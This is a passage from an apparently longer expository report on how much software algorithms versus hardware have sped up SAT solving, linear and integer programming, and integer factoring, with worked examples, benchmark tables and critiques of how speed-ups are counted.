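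Codel and colleagues don't list SATLUTION among the 2025 entrants, so it has no official result from that year. It is unclear whether language models rewrote the 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB. Yu and colleagues call it "the evolved solver" in passing but don't explain what evolved it, and the official results give only the names of its seven developers. SAtRes describes the 2026 main-track winner's symmetry breaking and Kissat search but doesn't mention language models. So no official win by a solver that language models rewrote has been confirmed yet.

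## SAT solving: new programs on old computers, and old programs on new ones

Running every winner on the same machine measures how much the programs improved, but not what faster machines contributed over the same years, or whether one kind of progress depends on the other. Finding out requires running old programs on a new computer and new programs on an old one. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, following a thought experiment that Sebastian Stiller suggested for integer programming.

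### Four combinations of program and computer

The researchers collected old computers from friends and colleagues. The oldest that could run a current operating system and current solvers was a Pentium III from 1999, with a 467 MHz processor and 1.5 GB of memory. Their new computer, bought in 2019, had 2.6 GHz Intel Xeon processors and 128 GB of memory.

The formulas were harder to choose. Glucose solved nearly every formula in a collection from the early 1990s in less than a second, while some recent competition formulas were too large for the old computer. The researchers settled on 200 formulas that others had sampled from the 2009 and 2012 contests. Each program had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per formula on both computers.

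The table gives the results from the corrected version of the paper, dated February 2021. The first three programs formed the old team and the next three the new team. The rest are some of the other programs the researchers ran. MapleSat19 is the 2019 competition winner, listed as Maple-LCM-DL in the table of winners above.

| Program | Year | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
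|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusat | 2003 | 38 | 71 |
| siege, version 3 | 2003 | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift | 2003 | 43 | 105 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 72 | 187 |
| satz | 1998 | 7 | 9 |
| SATO | 2000 | 17 | 19 |
| siege, version 4 | 2004 | 50 | 116 |
| MiniSat | 2008 | 83 | 173 |
| Lingeling | 2013 | 85 | 186 |
| Lingeling | 2019 | 67 | 178 |

On the old computer, the old programs solved 41 formulas on average and the new programs solved 92. On the new computer, the old programs solved 91 on average and the new programs solved 186.

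Fichte and his co-authors concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, but the lead for algorithms is very small. The best program of each team solved 105 formulas on the other era's computer, and the teams' averages differ by less than two formulas. If a formula counts as solved when any of a team's three programs solves it, the old programs on the new computer solved 134 and the new programs on the old computer solved 124. Version 4 of siege, which was not on the old team, solved 116 formulas on the new computer, more than any program in the table solved on the old one. These results fit a tie better than a win for either side.

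### Why the credit can't be divided

New hardware and new programs together added 145 formulas to the average. If we credit the hardware first, the new computer adds 49 formulas to the old programs' average, and the new programs add another 96. If we credit the programs first, they add 51 and the new computer adds 94. Hardware therefore accounts for about a third or about two-thirds of the gain, depending only on the order of the calculation.

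Ratios depend less on the order. The new computer multiplied the old team's average by 2.2 and the new team's by 2.0, so on a logarithmic scale hardware accounts for about half the combined gain either way. But these averages count solved formulas rather than measure speed, and the set had only 200 formulas. The new programs on the new computer came close to solving all of them, so a harder set might have shown a larger combined gain.

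Any fixed share also assumes that a faster machine helps every program about equally, which is far from true. SATO and satz, which predate the spread of clause learning, each solved two more formulas on hardware twenty years newer. The solvers that computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote for *The Art of Computer Programming* allow a cleaner comparison. He programmed several generations of methods in the same style and without special hardware tricks, so differences between them mostly reflect the methods. His DPLL solver solved six formulas on both the old computer and the new one, while his CDCL solver solved 30 on the old and 98 on the new.

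CDCL on the new computer solves 92 more formulas than DPLL on the old one. If we count the hardware upgrade first, it contributes nothing, because DPLL solves no more formulas on the new computer. If we count it after the switch to CDCL, it contributes 68 of the 92 formulas, or 74 percent. Both figures are correct, and they differ because most of the gain required both the new method and the new computer.

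The time limit helps explain this. A faster computer adds a formula to the count only if the program needs more than 900 seconds on the old machine and less than 900 on the new one. No formula in the set fell in that range for Knuth's DPLL solver. If a method's work doubles with each extra variable it has to guess, a machine 50 times faster lets it guess fewer than six more variables in the same time. CDCL often avoids that doubling, so it leaves many more formulas just over the limit, where a faster machine can solve them in time.

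The result of the challenge therefore depends on where the comparison starts. The old team dates from 2003, after clause learning and Chaff's techniques had spread, because the researchers wanted to compare modern CDCL solvers. If they had started with SATO, which is closer in age to the 1999 computer, the new computer would have added two solved formulas and switching to Glucose would have added 88. For Forklift, which is three years younger than SATO, each change adds 62. Hardware and algorithms contributed roughly equally in the years after the largest jump in SAT solving, but the balance would look very different with that jump included.

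### Programs that need new machines

The newest programs depend on recent hardware in another way. On the 1999 computer, MapleSat19 solved 72 formulas, fewer than the 2008 version of MiniSat. On the 2019 computer, MapleSat19 solved 187 and MiniSat solved 173. Lingeling's 2019 version also did worse than its 2013 version on the 1999 computer, but it was slightly behind on the 2019 computer too.

The researchers had no firm explanation. MapleSat19 keeps a record of learned clauses even after deleting them, so they checked whether it ran out of memory, but found no sign of this. They suspected data structures designed for large caches (fast memory inside the processor) and rules for learning and restarting that had been tuned on modern machines. Version 3 of siege, an old program that already used the cache carefully, gained more from the new computer than Jerusat did.

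Measured algorithmic progress on fixed hardware depends on which hardware is used. MapleSat19 solves 29 more formulas than Forklift on the 1999 computer and 82 more on the 2019 one. Biere and colleagues ran the competition winners on processors from 2016, which suit recent programs much better than the machines of 2002 would have. Part of the progress they measured therefore comes from newer programs making better use of newer machines.

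### The corrected figures

An earlier version of the paper, from 2020, seemed to give an even more striking example. Its old team was GRASP, zChaff (Chaff's 2001 release) and siege, which solved 76, 71 and 93 formulas on the new computer. GRASP had solved 73 on the old one, so it improved by only three formulas despite twenty years of hardware progress. Glucose, CaDiCaL and MapleSat19 solved 106, 98 and 77 on the old computer, and the new team solved between 188 and 195 on the new one.

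GRASP's result on the old computer should have looked odd, because it solved 73 formulas to zChaff's 48, whereas Chaff solved more than twice as many as GRASP in the reruns by Biere's group. The researchers had not checked whether the programs' answers were correct. When they did, they found nine wrong answers from zChaff and a bug in GRASP's formula reader that made its behaviour unpredictable, so they dropped both programs.

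The corrected version also ran the new computer at its basic speed of 2.6 GHz instead of 3 GHz, because processors can't hold the higher speed reliably. The old team's average on the new computer still rose from 80 to 91, because Forklift and Jerusat had replaced the two faulty programs. The new team's lead in the exchange shrank from about 14 formulas to less than two.

Fichte and his co-authors acknowledge other limitations. They used one benchmark set and warned that the results might not carry over to another. They could test only programs that had survived, and compared the search for old code to "digging through a burnt library". The source code of siege seems to be lost. The benchmark set has also been popular for tuning solvers, which probably helped the newer programs. However, the 512 MB limit kept the new computer from using most of its memory, although doubling the limit made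 little difference to the solvers they tried.

### Five years of competition times

The challenge compares only the start and end of a period, so it can't show whether progress between them was smooth. Grace had studied a shorter period, using the results of the SAT Competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, which recorded how long each program took on each formula. Most formulas changed between competitions, but 189 industrial and handcrafted ones appeared and were solved in two consecutive competitions. For each of these, she divided the fastest time in the later competition by the fastest time in the earlier one.

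On average, the formulas took 35 percent less time to solve after two years, or 19 percent less per year. The yearly reduction was 13 percent between 2007 and 2009 and 36 percent between 2009 and 2011.

Individual formulas varied widely around this average. The ratios of later to earlier solving time were spread almost evenly between zero and one, so roughly one formula in ten became at least ten times faster to solve, while many others barely improved. About 6 percent of the times changed by less than one percent, and a few formulas took two to ten times longer than before.

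Solving times fell faster for harder formulas. Formulas that initially took less than a second needed 9 percent less time each year, those that took between one and 100 seconds needed 14 percent less, and those that took more than 100 seconds needed 24 percent less. If every program had simply become faster by a constant factor, the three figures would be about equal. Grace also inferred that if slow formulas improve the most, progress on any one formula should slow down as its solving time falls.

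The acceleration after 2009 is less certain than the averages suggest. The first interval contains 138 formulas and the second only 51, most of them hard. But progress was also faster in the second interval on formulas of similar initial difficulty, so the mix of formulas alone can't explain the difference. The organisers also changed computers in 2011. The new processors had a slightly lower clock speed, but four times the cache and 16 times the memory. Grace judged the difference too large for the hardware to explain, but some solvers were later found to gain a great deal from large caches, which makes a hardware explanation harder to rule out.

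The reruns of the competition winners give the opposite order. The best 2009 winner solved 327 more formulas than the best 2007 winner, and the best 2011 winner solved 187 more than the best 2009 winner. Grace's averages include only formulas that some program had already solved in the earlier year, because a ratio of solving times needs a finite time for both years. They therefore leave out formulas that went from unsolved to solved, which make up the whole gain in the reruns.

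### The summary figure and the tables

Grace summarises the improvement in SAT solving as 5 to 15 percent a year, but most of the figures in her tables are higher. Besides the 19 percent for repeated formulas, she calculated progress on random formulas, which the organisers generate for each contest from the same recipes. About half of these are satisfiable, and satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas take very different amounts of time to solve, so the median would jump back and forth between the two groups. She therefore compared times at the 25th percentile, which fell by 12 percent a year, and at the 75th, which fell by 29 percent.

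Grace doesn't explain the gap between her summary and her tables. The summary range roughly matches the results for the repeated formulas between 2007 and 2009, or for the easy and middling formulas over the whole period, so it may be left over from an earlier calculation. The difference affects the comparison with hardware, in which SAT solving fell well short of her overall range. A machine that doubles in speed every two years cuts running time by 29 percent a year. But at 19 percent a year, SAT solvers improved at about 60 percent of that pace, measured in logarithms, which is inside the range. The slower random formulas improved as fast as hardware.

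Even the table figures are probably too low, as Grace acknowledged, because her method gives every formula equal weight, whatever its initial time. If a program solves a formula in 0.1 seconds by a lucky guess, and the best program two years later needs ten seconds, the ratio of new time to old is 100. This one formula can cancel the gains on dozens of others. A hundredfold speedup gives a ratio of 0.01, which hardly lowers the average more than a ratio of 0.1 would.

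Tuning could bias the figures upwards, since developers can practise on published formulas that are later reused. Grace thought this effect was small because performance improved even faster on random formulas, which are never reused. That is true at the 75th percentile but not at the 25th, which weakens her argument.

### Single formulas

Grace reproduced a table compiled by João Marques-Silva that covers single formulas over a longer period. It gives the time in seconds that a leading solver from each year needed. A time above 3,000 means the solver had not finished when the test stopped.

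| Formula | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf1355-638 | 1,805.21 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| ssa2670-136 | 40.66 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| dubois100 | over 3,000 | 11.85 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| pret150_25 | over 3,000 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| aim200-2_0-no-1 | over 3,000 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 2dlx_..._bug005 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | 2.9 |
| c6288 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |

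The time needed to solve the formula bf1355-638 fell from half an hour to about a tenth of a second in two years, a speed-up of roughly 16,000 times. Machines that double in speed every two years would need 28 years to match that. Over the next five years, solving the formula became another 11 times faster. No solver could solve the formula from the 2dlx family until 2001, when it took three seconds.

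Grace could not tell which computers Marques-Silva had used, so hardware may account for some of the gains. A second table of his suggests that hardware contributed little for the formula bf1355-638. In that table, the 1994 solver Posit took 311 seconds and GRASP took 0.02. Both times were less than a fifth of those in the first table, but Posit's was again about 16,000 times longer than GRASP's. However, Marques-Silva chose the formulas in the first table to illustrate fast progress, so they don't show how common such leaps are.

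The slides of IBM Research's *Modern SAT Solvers* (2011) reprint the first table with the comment that solvers have "continually improved over time". That describes any single row poorly, but it fits much better when the rows are added up. Marques-Silva's second table covers nine formulas, with a limit of 1,800 seconds. Posit solved two of them, GRASP four, Chaff six, and MiniSat and the 2008 solver PicoSAT seven each. The totals look like steady progress with a slowdown at the end. Most individual formulas, though, went from unsolved to solved in minutes or seconds when a particular program arrived, and their times changed little afterwards, sometimes for the worse. Chaff needed 17 seconds for one of them, MiniSat 111 and PicoSAT 45.

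Counting solved formulas across a large set can smooth out the jumps in individual ones. Suppose each of 200 formulas becomes solvable in a single leap, in a year chosen at random from a span of twenty. On average, ten become solvable each year, give or take about three. With 2,000 formulas, the average is a hundred a year, give or take about ten. The larger the set, the closer the growth in the total number solved comes to a straight line.

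Measured progress also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose two formulas each take 100 seconds, and two years later one takes 1 second and the other still takes 100. By Grace's method, the pair takes about half as long. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the speed-ups, gives a tenfold speed-up. A reader can't tell from either number that all the progress happened on one formula.

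The smoothing works only when the jumps fall in different years. If one idea makes many formulas solvable at once, the total also jumps, however large the benchmark set is. This happened with Chaff in the reruns of the competition winners.

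## Linear and integer programming: speed-ups release by release

Airlines, oil companies and factories have paid for linear and integer programming solvers for decades. Some old releases still exist, so researchers can rerun them, as others did with the SAT competition winners. Unlike the SAT comparison, this one follows individual programs from one release to the next.

### A small planning problem

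A workshop makes desks and bookcases. A desk takes 6 hours of carpentry and 1 hour of painting and earns $50. A bookcase takes 4 hours of carpentry and 2 of painting and earns $40. The workshop has 24 hours of carpentry and 6 hours of painting a week. If x is the number of desks and y the number of bookcases, the task is to make 50x + 40y as large as possible within two constraints:

- 6x + 4y ≤ 24 (carpentry)
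- x + 2y ≤ 6 (painting)

This is a linear program because the goal and the constraints involve only multiplying the unknowns by fixed numbers and adding the results. The best plan is 3 desks and 1.5 bookcases, which earns $210. If the workshop can sell only whole desks and bookcases, the problem becomes an integer program. Rounding down to 3 desks and 1 bookcase earns $190, but making 4 desks and no bookcases earns $200. A mixed-integer program requires whole numbers for only some of the quantities.

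George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 relies on the fact that at least one best plan lies at a corner of the region that the constraints allow. It starts at one corner and moves to better neighbouring corners until no neighbour is better. In the workshop, it starts with no desks and no bookcases, moves to 4 desks, and then to 3 desks and 1.5 bookcases. The dual simplex method, which Lemke proposed in 1954, starts with a plan that earns too much because it breaks a constraint, and repairs it step by step. This helps when a solver adds a constraint to a problem it has already solved, because it can start from the old answer. Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, became practical after a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar. They move through the middle of the region and usually finish with a step called crossover, which moves to a corner.

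For integer programs, solvers use branch-and-bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number rule and gets $210, an upper limit on what any whole-number plan can earn. It then splits the problem by the number of bookcases. With at least 2 bookcases, the best plan is 2 of each, for $180. With at most 1, the best plan has 3⅓ desks and earns about $207, so the solver splits again by the number of desks. At most 3 desks gives $190, and at least 4 gives $200. No open branch can beat $200, so the search ends after five linear programs. In large models the number of branches can grow very quickly, as the number of guesses does in SAT.

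Cutting planes are extra constraints that remove fractional plans without removing any whole-number ones. Halving the carpentry constraint gives 3x + 2y ≤ 12, and adding the painting constraint gives 4x + 4y ≤ 18, or x + y ≤ 4.5. Whole numbers can't add up to 4.5, so x + y ≤ 4. With this cut, the linear program returns 4 desks and no bookcases, so the solver doesn't have to branch.

Presolve simplifies the model before the search. Robert Bixby, who founded the company behind the solver CPLEX and later co-founded its rival Gurobi, gives an example in his slides *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015). The task is to make x + y as large as possible, where x and y are whole numbers, possibly negative, and 2x + 2y ≤ 1. Branch-and-bound alone never finishes, because each time it restricts one number, the other can change to compensate. Presolve divides the constraint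 by 2 and rounds 0.5 down to 0, which shows that x + y is at most 0. Bixby found the same problem in a customer's model with only 51 variables, where neither the best plan nor the upper limit had moved after 1.4 days and 32 million branches.

### Twelve releases of CPLEX

In late 2007 Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX on identical computers, from 1.2 (1991), the first that could handle integer problems, to 11.0 (2007). He took 2,791 integer programs from companies and universities and removed easy models, duplicates and a few whose linear programs were very hard. His slides say 1,852 models remained, but *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) gives 1,892. Each run had a limit of 30,000 seconds. For each pair of consecutive versions, he calculated the geometric mean of the speed-ups on the models that at least one of the two solved.

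The table combines these results with the company's later tests of Gurobi, whose first release was about as fast as CPLEX 11.0. The average for the seven other CPLEX releases follows from the total.

| Release | Year | Times faster than the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 2.1 | | 3.1 |
| CPLEX 3.0 | 1994 | nearly 5.5 |
| CPLEX 6.0 | | little or no gain |
| CPLEX 6.5 | 1998 | over 10 |
| Seven other CPLEX releases | to 2007 | about 2 on average |
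| Gurobi 2.0 | 2009 | 2.4 |
| Gurobi 3.0 | 2010 | 2.2 |
| Gurobi 4.0 | | 1.3 |
| Gurobi 5.0 | | 2.0 |
| Gurobi 6.0 | | 2.2 |
| Gurobi 6.5 | 2015 | 1.4 |

Multiplying the speed-ups from each CPLEX release gives a factor of 29,530 in 16 years, or about 1.9 a year. At that pace, the tenfold gain of version 6.5 equals about 3.6 years of progress, and it makes up a little over a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. Such uneven gains are the basis for Grace's remark that some releases brought more than five times the progress of others. Hernandez and Brown nevertheless describe the gains over 21 years of CPLEX and Gurobi as "steady", which is reasonable over that span, since no later release came near the 1998 gain. They also note that Gurobi's chief executive designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show a lot of progress.

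### Theory that waited for a program

The 1998 jump came mostly from ideas that were already known. Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson had used cutting planes in 1954 to find the shortest tour of 42 cities, and Ralph Gomory turned them into a general method a few years later. In 1983 Crowder, Johnson and Padberg modified a commercial solver to use cuts and presolve, and in 1987 Van Roy and Wolsey did the same with another. Both teams solved practical models that had seemed too hard to solve, but commercial solvers still used the branch-and-bound of the 1970s and got faster only because computers and linear programming improved.

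For version 6.5, Bixby and his colleagues went through about thirty years of this work and put as much of it as possible into the program. Bixby attributes the long wait to the codes of the 1970s, which were good enough to dominate the field. Their dominance, he says, "led to stagnation". They were also closed systems, which researchers found hard to build on. His account is first-hand, but his own company ended the wait. Part of the reason may also be technical. Each cut requires solving another linear program, so cuts are much more useful once the dual simplex method is fast, and CPLEX's implementation of it matured only in 1994.

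The dual simplex method was about forty years old before solvers used it much outside branch-and-bound. That changed after CPLEX got stuck on an airline's fleet-assignment model with 6,711 variables in the late 1980s, still without a solution after seven hours on a Cray supercomputer. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, lists the times that a later version of CPLEX needed for this model on one workstation. The original simplex method took 27,765 seconds and the barrier method 1,400. The dual method took 2,440 seconds with Dantzig's rule for choosing the next step, and 273 with the steepest-edge rule, which accounts for the length of each step.

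In SAT solving, clause learning also produced gains only after Chaff made it fast, but version 6.5 added many ideas at once. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes progress in integer programming as cumulative, with no single technique explaining the gains. Cumulative progress can still produce a jump when one release combines decades of small ideas.

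### How large is the total?

Bixby's factor of 29,530 is less reliable than the individual speed-ups multiplied to get it. Suppose a first version solves model A in 30,000 seconds and fails on model B, a second solves A in 300 seconds and still fails on B, and a third solves both in 300. The first step counts only A, which became 100 times faster. The second step counts A, which didn't change, and B, which is recorded as 100 times faster because a failure counts as 30,000 seconds, so the geometric mean is 10. The product of the two steps is 1,000, although the recorded time for each model fell by a factor of only 100.

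Andrea Lodi compared the first and last versions, 1.2 and 11.0, and found a speed-up of 67.9 on 1,734 models. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites this result. The figure is too low because version 1.2 reached the time limit on most models. Of the full 1,852 models, version 1.2 solved 15.0 percent and version 11.0 solved 67.1 percent. Measuring the true average speed-up would require letting version 1.2 run for years.

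The difference affects the claim that ends Bixby's slides. As in the SAT time leap, he compares a new solver on an old machine with an old solver on a new machine, here from 1991 and 2015. The SAT comparison was nearly a tie, but Bixby says the new solver on the old machine wins by a factor of about 400. He seems to have calculated this figure rather than measured it. He puts the total speed-up from algorithms between 1991 and 2015 at 1.1 million, so a lead of 400 implies that machines became about 2,800 times faster. If Lodi's factor replaces the chained one, the lead disappears. The result therefore depends mostly on how one counts the models that the old solver couldn't finish.

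### The production-planning model

The best-known evidence that algorithms have improved faster than hardware is a 43-million-fold speed-up on a production-planning problem, which the US President's science advisers cited in 2010. The programmer brianpeiris quotes their passage in *Algorithms Rule Performance*. It credits the example to Martin Grötschel and says the problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and about one minute in 2003. *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011), a post from the University of Washington's computer science department, quotes Ed Lazowska, a professor there who worked on the advisers' report, as saying that algorithms made Moore's law "look trivial".

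Bixby ran three versions of CPLEX on one 2 GHz Pentium 4 computer to solve a linear program with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Version 1.0 from 1988 took 29.8 days, version 5.0 from 1997 took 1.5 hours, and version 9.0 from 2003 took 59.1 seconds, a total speed-up of about 43,500 times. Bixby's slides contain this model, and Grötschel acknowledges in a lecture on linear programming that he used Bixby's information and some of his slides.

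Nobody ran the model on a 1988 computer. The 82-year figure comes from multiplying the 29.8 days by 1,000, the estimated gain in processor speed. The algorithmic factor does come from runs on the same hardware, but three measurements are too few to show whether progress was smooth. The speed-up averaged about twofold a year in both intervals, but any jumps within an interval would not show up in that average.

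Grace thought the production-planning example was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups", and Bixby's other results support her. Over a set of linear programs, he found that algorithms became about 3,300 times faster on average between 1988 and 2004. The algorithmic speed-up on the production-planning model was 13 times that average. Machines became 1,600 times faster over the same period, so on a logarithmic scale the average algorithmic gain was only about a tenth larger than the hardware gain.

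Size probably explains part of the difference. In another Bixby study, covering 1997 to 2001, the average linear program became 2.3 times faster to solve, but models with more than 500,000 constraints became over 20 times faster. Slides by Bixby (2009) show a very different pattern for a model that plans the next day's operations. Its first linear program took more than 40 hours to solve with the 1988 version of CPLEX, 18 minutes with the 1994 version and 12 minutes with the 2004 version. Nearly all of the gain came in the first six years, when the solver switched to the dual simplex method. This model alone would suggest that progress almost stopped after 1994.

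### From 2001 to 2020

Koch, Berthold, Pedersen and Vanaret compared three solvers from 2000 to 2003 with five from 2017 to 2020 on multiple problems, using the fastest result from each group for each problem. This "virtual best" solver shows what a user with access to all the programs in a group could have done. They ran both groups on the same 3.6 GHz Intel computer, with the new solvers using either one or eight threads (streams of calculation that can run in parallel).

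To measure the hardware speed-up separately, Koch and colleagues ran unchanged code on the new computer and on an 870 MHz Pentium III. On 16 network problems the new computer was about 20 times faster, though it ran at only about half that speed when other work kept all its cores busy. In a test of the barrier method on 33 linear programs, the speed-up was a factor of 21.

Their results for the two decades were:

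| | Linear programs | Integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | about 20 times | about 20 times |
| Algorithms | about 9 times | about 50 times |
| Both together | about 180 times | about 1,000 times |
| Problems that both groups solved within 24 hours | 56 of 60 | 105 of 339 |

In logarithms, the algorithmic gain is about 70 percent as large as the hardware gain for linear programs and 130 percent for integer programs. Grace's range of 50 to 100 percent fits the first and falls short of the second. The factor of 50 also leaves out the integer programs that only the new solvers could handle. Of the 240 models in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, 149 defeated every old solver for a full day on the modern computer. The new solvers needed less than ten minutes for 123 of them and 104 seconds on average. (One passage in the paper, and the slides, give 156 models instead of 149.)

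Koch and colleagues refused to combine the unsolved models with the others into one number, because the result would depend on arbitrary choices. Assuming an unsolved model finished at the time limit gives a speed-up of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Assuming it took 100 times the limit gives a speed-up of up to 8,125. A speed-up figure for integer programming therefore means little without the rule used for unsolved models.

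Progress on individual models comes in the same jumps as progress on single SAT formulas. According to Koch and colleagues, a model almost always goes from unsolvable to solvable because of better algorithms. Algorithms and hardware then both bring steady gains until the model is easy, after which only hardware speeds it up. No solver could handle one linear program with 29 million variables when its creators published it in January 2008. In April 2009 a solver finished it after 139 days. A later solver on a larger machine took 16.5 hours.

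Faster hardware alone rarely brings a model within the time limit. Only 14 models took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so a machine twelve times faster would have let them solve few more within two hours. The oldest SAT solvers also gained little from a new computer, while later ones gained more. Developers have tuned recent solvers on the MIPLIB models, which inflates the measured progress. Because the study compares two groups of solvers, it can't show which years the gains came in.

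### Linear programming slows down

Bixby reported in 2012 that the standard methods for linear programs had seen essentially no improvement since 2004, while Gurobi was roughly doubling its speed on integer programs with most releases. His 2022 slides date the standstill from 2004 to about 2015, followed by a threefold gain for the simplex methods on large models. The ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues measured is consistent with this, because they compared solvers from before 2004 with new ones that could use eight threads, mostly on models that had given solvers trouble. They also observed that individual methods often hadn't become faster, but users had a better choice of methods.

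The slowdown also matters for integer programs, since solvers must solve the first linear program before they can branch. Bixby estimated that this step blocked about 2 percent of real integer models.

The largest recorded gains in linear programming software came after the mid-1980s, when many specialists thought the software had little room left to improve.

### Solvers on graphics processors

As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of simple calculations at once. The simplex and barrier methods solve systems of equations whose entries are mostly zeros, a task GPUs handle poorly. Newer solvers use first-order methods, which need little more than repeated multiplication of the table of constraints by a list of numbers. The best known is PDLP, which David Applegate and colleagues published in 2021.

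In the workshop, such a method keeps a tentative plan and tentative prices for an hour of carpentry and an hour of painting. If the plan uses more carpentry hours than are available, the method raises the price of carpentry. If a desk earns more than its hours cost, the method adds desks to the plan. After many small corrections, the prices settle at $7.50 for carpentry and $5 for painting. At these prices, the 24 available hours of carpentry and 6 of painting are worth $210. The plan of 3 desks and 1.5 bookcases earns exactly that amount, which proves that it is optimal. Each correction takes little computation, but an accurate answer may require very many corrections.

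These solvers have improved quickly. *HPR-LP* (2024) compares its solver with cuPDLP.jl, a GPU version of PDLP, on 380 linear programs taken from integer models. HPR-LP cut the average time from 9.6 to 5.1 seconds at the loosest accuracy and from 28.4 to 11.9 seconds at the strictest. On 383 such programs at a tolerance of one part in 10,000, *cuPDLPx* (2025) reports 5.2 seconds for its own solver, 6.5 for HPR-LP and 11.1 for cuPDLP.

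Whether GPU-accelerated first-order methods beat the established solvers depends heavily on the model. *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) compares several of them with Gurobi on 18 linear programming models from MIPLIB 2017, at a tolerance of one part in 100 million. Among 17 of these models, one of the methods, HPR-LP, was faster than Gurobi on nine, including three on which Gurobi failed or ran out of memory. Gurobi was faster on seven, and neither solved the last. One model took HPR-LP 3.2 seconds and Gurobi 1,862 seconds, about 580 times as long. Another took HPR-LP 3.6 hours and Gurobi seven minutes.

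By the virtual-best standard, this looks like a jump for large linear programs. A user who added HPR-LP to Gurobi and kept the faster answer each time would solve the 13 models both can handle about 3.8 times faster on average. Linear programming algorithms improved by about 12 percent a year between 2001 and 2020, so at that rate the gain equals roughly 12 years of progress. But the estimate rests on very few models, and the gain isn't purely algorithmic, because HPR-LP runs on a different kind of chip. *cuPDLP-C* (2023) tested solvers on unequal machines, with the conventional solvers on a desktop processor and the GPU solvers on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip.

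All of these timings come from researchers who develop GPU solvers, so independent confirmation matters. The usual neutral source is Hans Mittelmann's public benchmarks. The developers of cuPDLPx used 49 of his linear programs and reported speed-ups of three to seven times at the looser tolerance, but they ran the tests themselves and compared their program mainly with other GPU solvers. The survey *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that some recent Chinese solvers, such as COPT, rank among the best in Mittelmann's simplex, barrier and integer programming benchmarks, but those rankings don't test whether first-order methods on GPUs have overtaken conventional ones.

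First-order methods on GPUs have so far helped less with integer programming. Branch-and-bound solves thousands of slightly different linear programs, and the dual simplex method can restart each one from a neighbouring corner. A first-order method stops close to an optimum but usually not at a corner, so the solver must move to one, a step called crossover, before it can branch. Bixby had already found that the crossover after barrier methods took a growing share of the time, because nobody had managed to run its simplex steps efficiently in parallel. A GPU can therefore help most with the 2 percent or so of integer models whose first linear program is the obstacle.

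## Factoring large numbers on ordinary computers

Measured progress in integer programming depends on which models a tester includes and how the tester counts unsolved ones. Factoring avoids most of this problem because the hard instances are all alike. Each is the product of two large primes of about equal length, which the solver has to recover. The difficulty depends almost entirely on the number of digits, so the largest number factored so far is a reasonable measure of the field's progress.

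The RSA encryption system, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In 1991 their company published a list of challenge numbers, and most factoring records since then have been for numbers on that list. Cook points out in *New RSA number factored* that the names are confusing. RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, but RSA-768 has 768 binary digits, or 232 decimal digits.

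Hill's *The Number Field Sieve* describes how to factor an unfamiliar number, starting with quick methods that find any small factors. The challenge numbers have no small factors, so only the slow general methods work on them.

### From two squares to a factor

Every general method that has set a record since 1970 uses the difference of two squares. For example, 3589 equals 67² − 30², which is (67 − 30) × (67 + 30), or 37 × 97.

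Pierre de Fermat found such squares by direct search in the seventeenth century. For 3589, the search starts at 60, the first whole number whose square exceeds 3589. It subtracts 3589 from the square of each whole number in turn and stops when the result is itself a square, which happens at the eighth attempt, 67. For a number with hundreds of digits, this search would never finish unless the two factors were very close together.

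In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik saw that the difference of the two squares need not equal the number. It is enough if the number divides the difference. The first five attempts already contain the necessary material:

| x | x² − 3589 | Prime factors |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 11 | 11 |
| 61 | 132 | 2 × 2 × 3 × 11 |
| 62 | 255 | 3 × 5 × 17 |
| 63 | 380 | 2 × 2 × 5 × 19 |
| 64 | 507 | 3 × 13 × 13 |

None of the results is a square, but their product, 11 × 132 × 507, is 858², because it contains each of the primes 2, 3, 11 and 13 exactly twice. The product 60 × 61 × 64 leaves a remainder of 955 when divided by 3589. Subtracting 3589 from 60², 61² and 64² didn't change their remainders, so 955² and 858² leave the same remainder, and 3589 must divide their difference.

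That difference is (955 − 858) × (955 + 858), or 97 × 1813. Euclid's method for finding the largest common divisor of two numbers, which is fast even for huge ones, gives 97 for 97 and 3589, and 37 for 1813 and 3589. About half of such combinations fail because both primes divide the same bracket, and the solver then tries another.

### The quadratic sieve

A number is smooth if it has no prime factor above a chosen bound. With a bound of 13, the results for 60, 61 and 64 are smooth, and those for 62 and 63 are not. To combine smooth results into a square, the solver only needs to know which primes appear an odd number of times in each. For 11 this is the prime 11, for 132 it is 3 and 11, and for 507 it is 3. In the product of all three, every prime appears an even number of times, so the product is a square. Once there are more smooth results than primes up to the bound, some combination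 must multiply to a square, and the solver finds it by solving a large system of linear equations.

Finding smooth results takes most of the time, since almost every candidate fails. In the early 1980s Carl Pomerance proposed the quadratic sieve, which avoids dividing each candidate by every prime. If 11 divides the result for x = 60, it also divides the results for 71, 82, 93 and so on. The program therefore steps through those places in a long list, 11 at a time, and adds the logarithm of 11 at each one. It does the same for the other primes, and the places with the highest totals are the smooth results.

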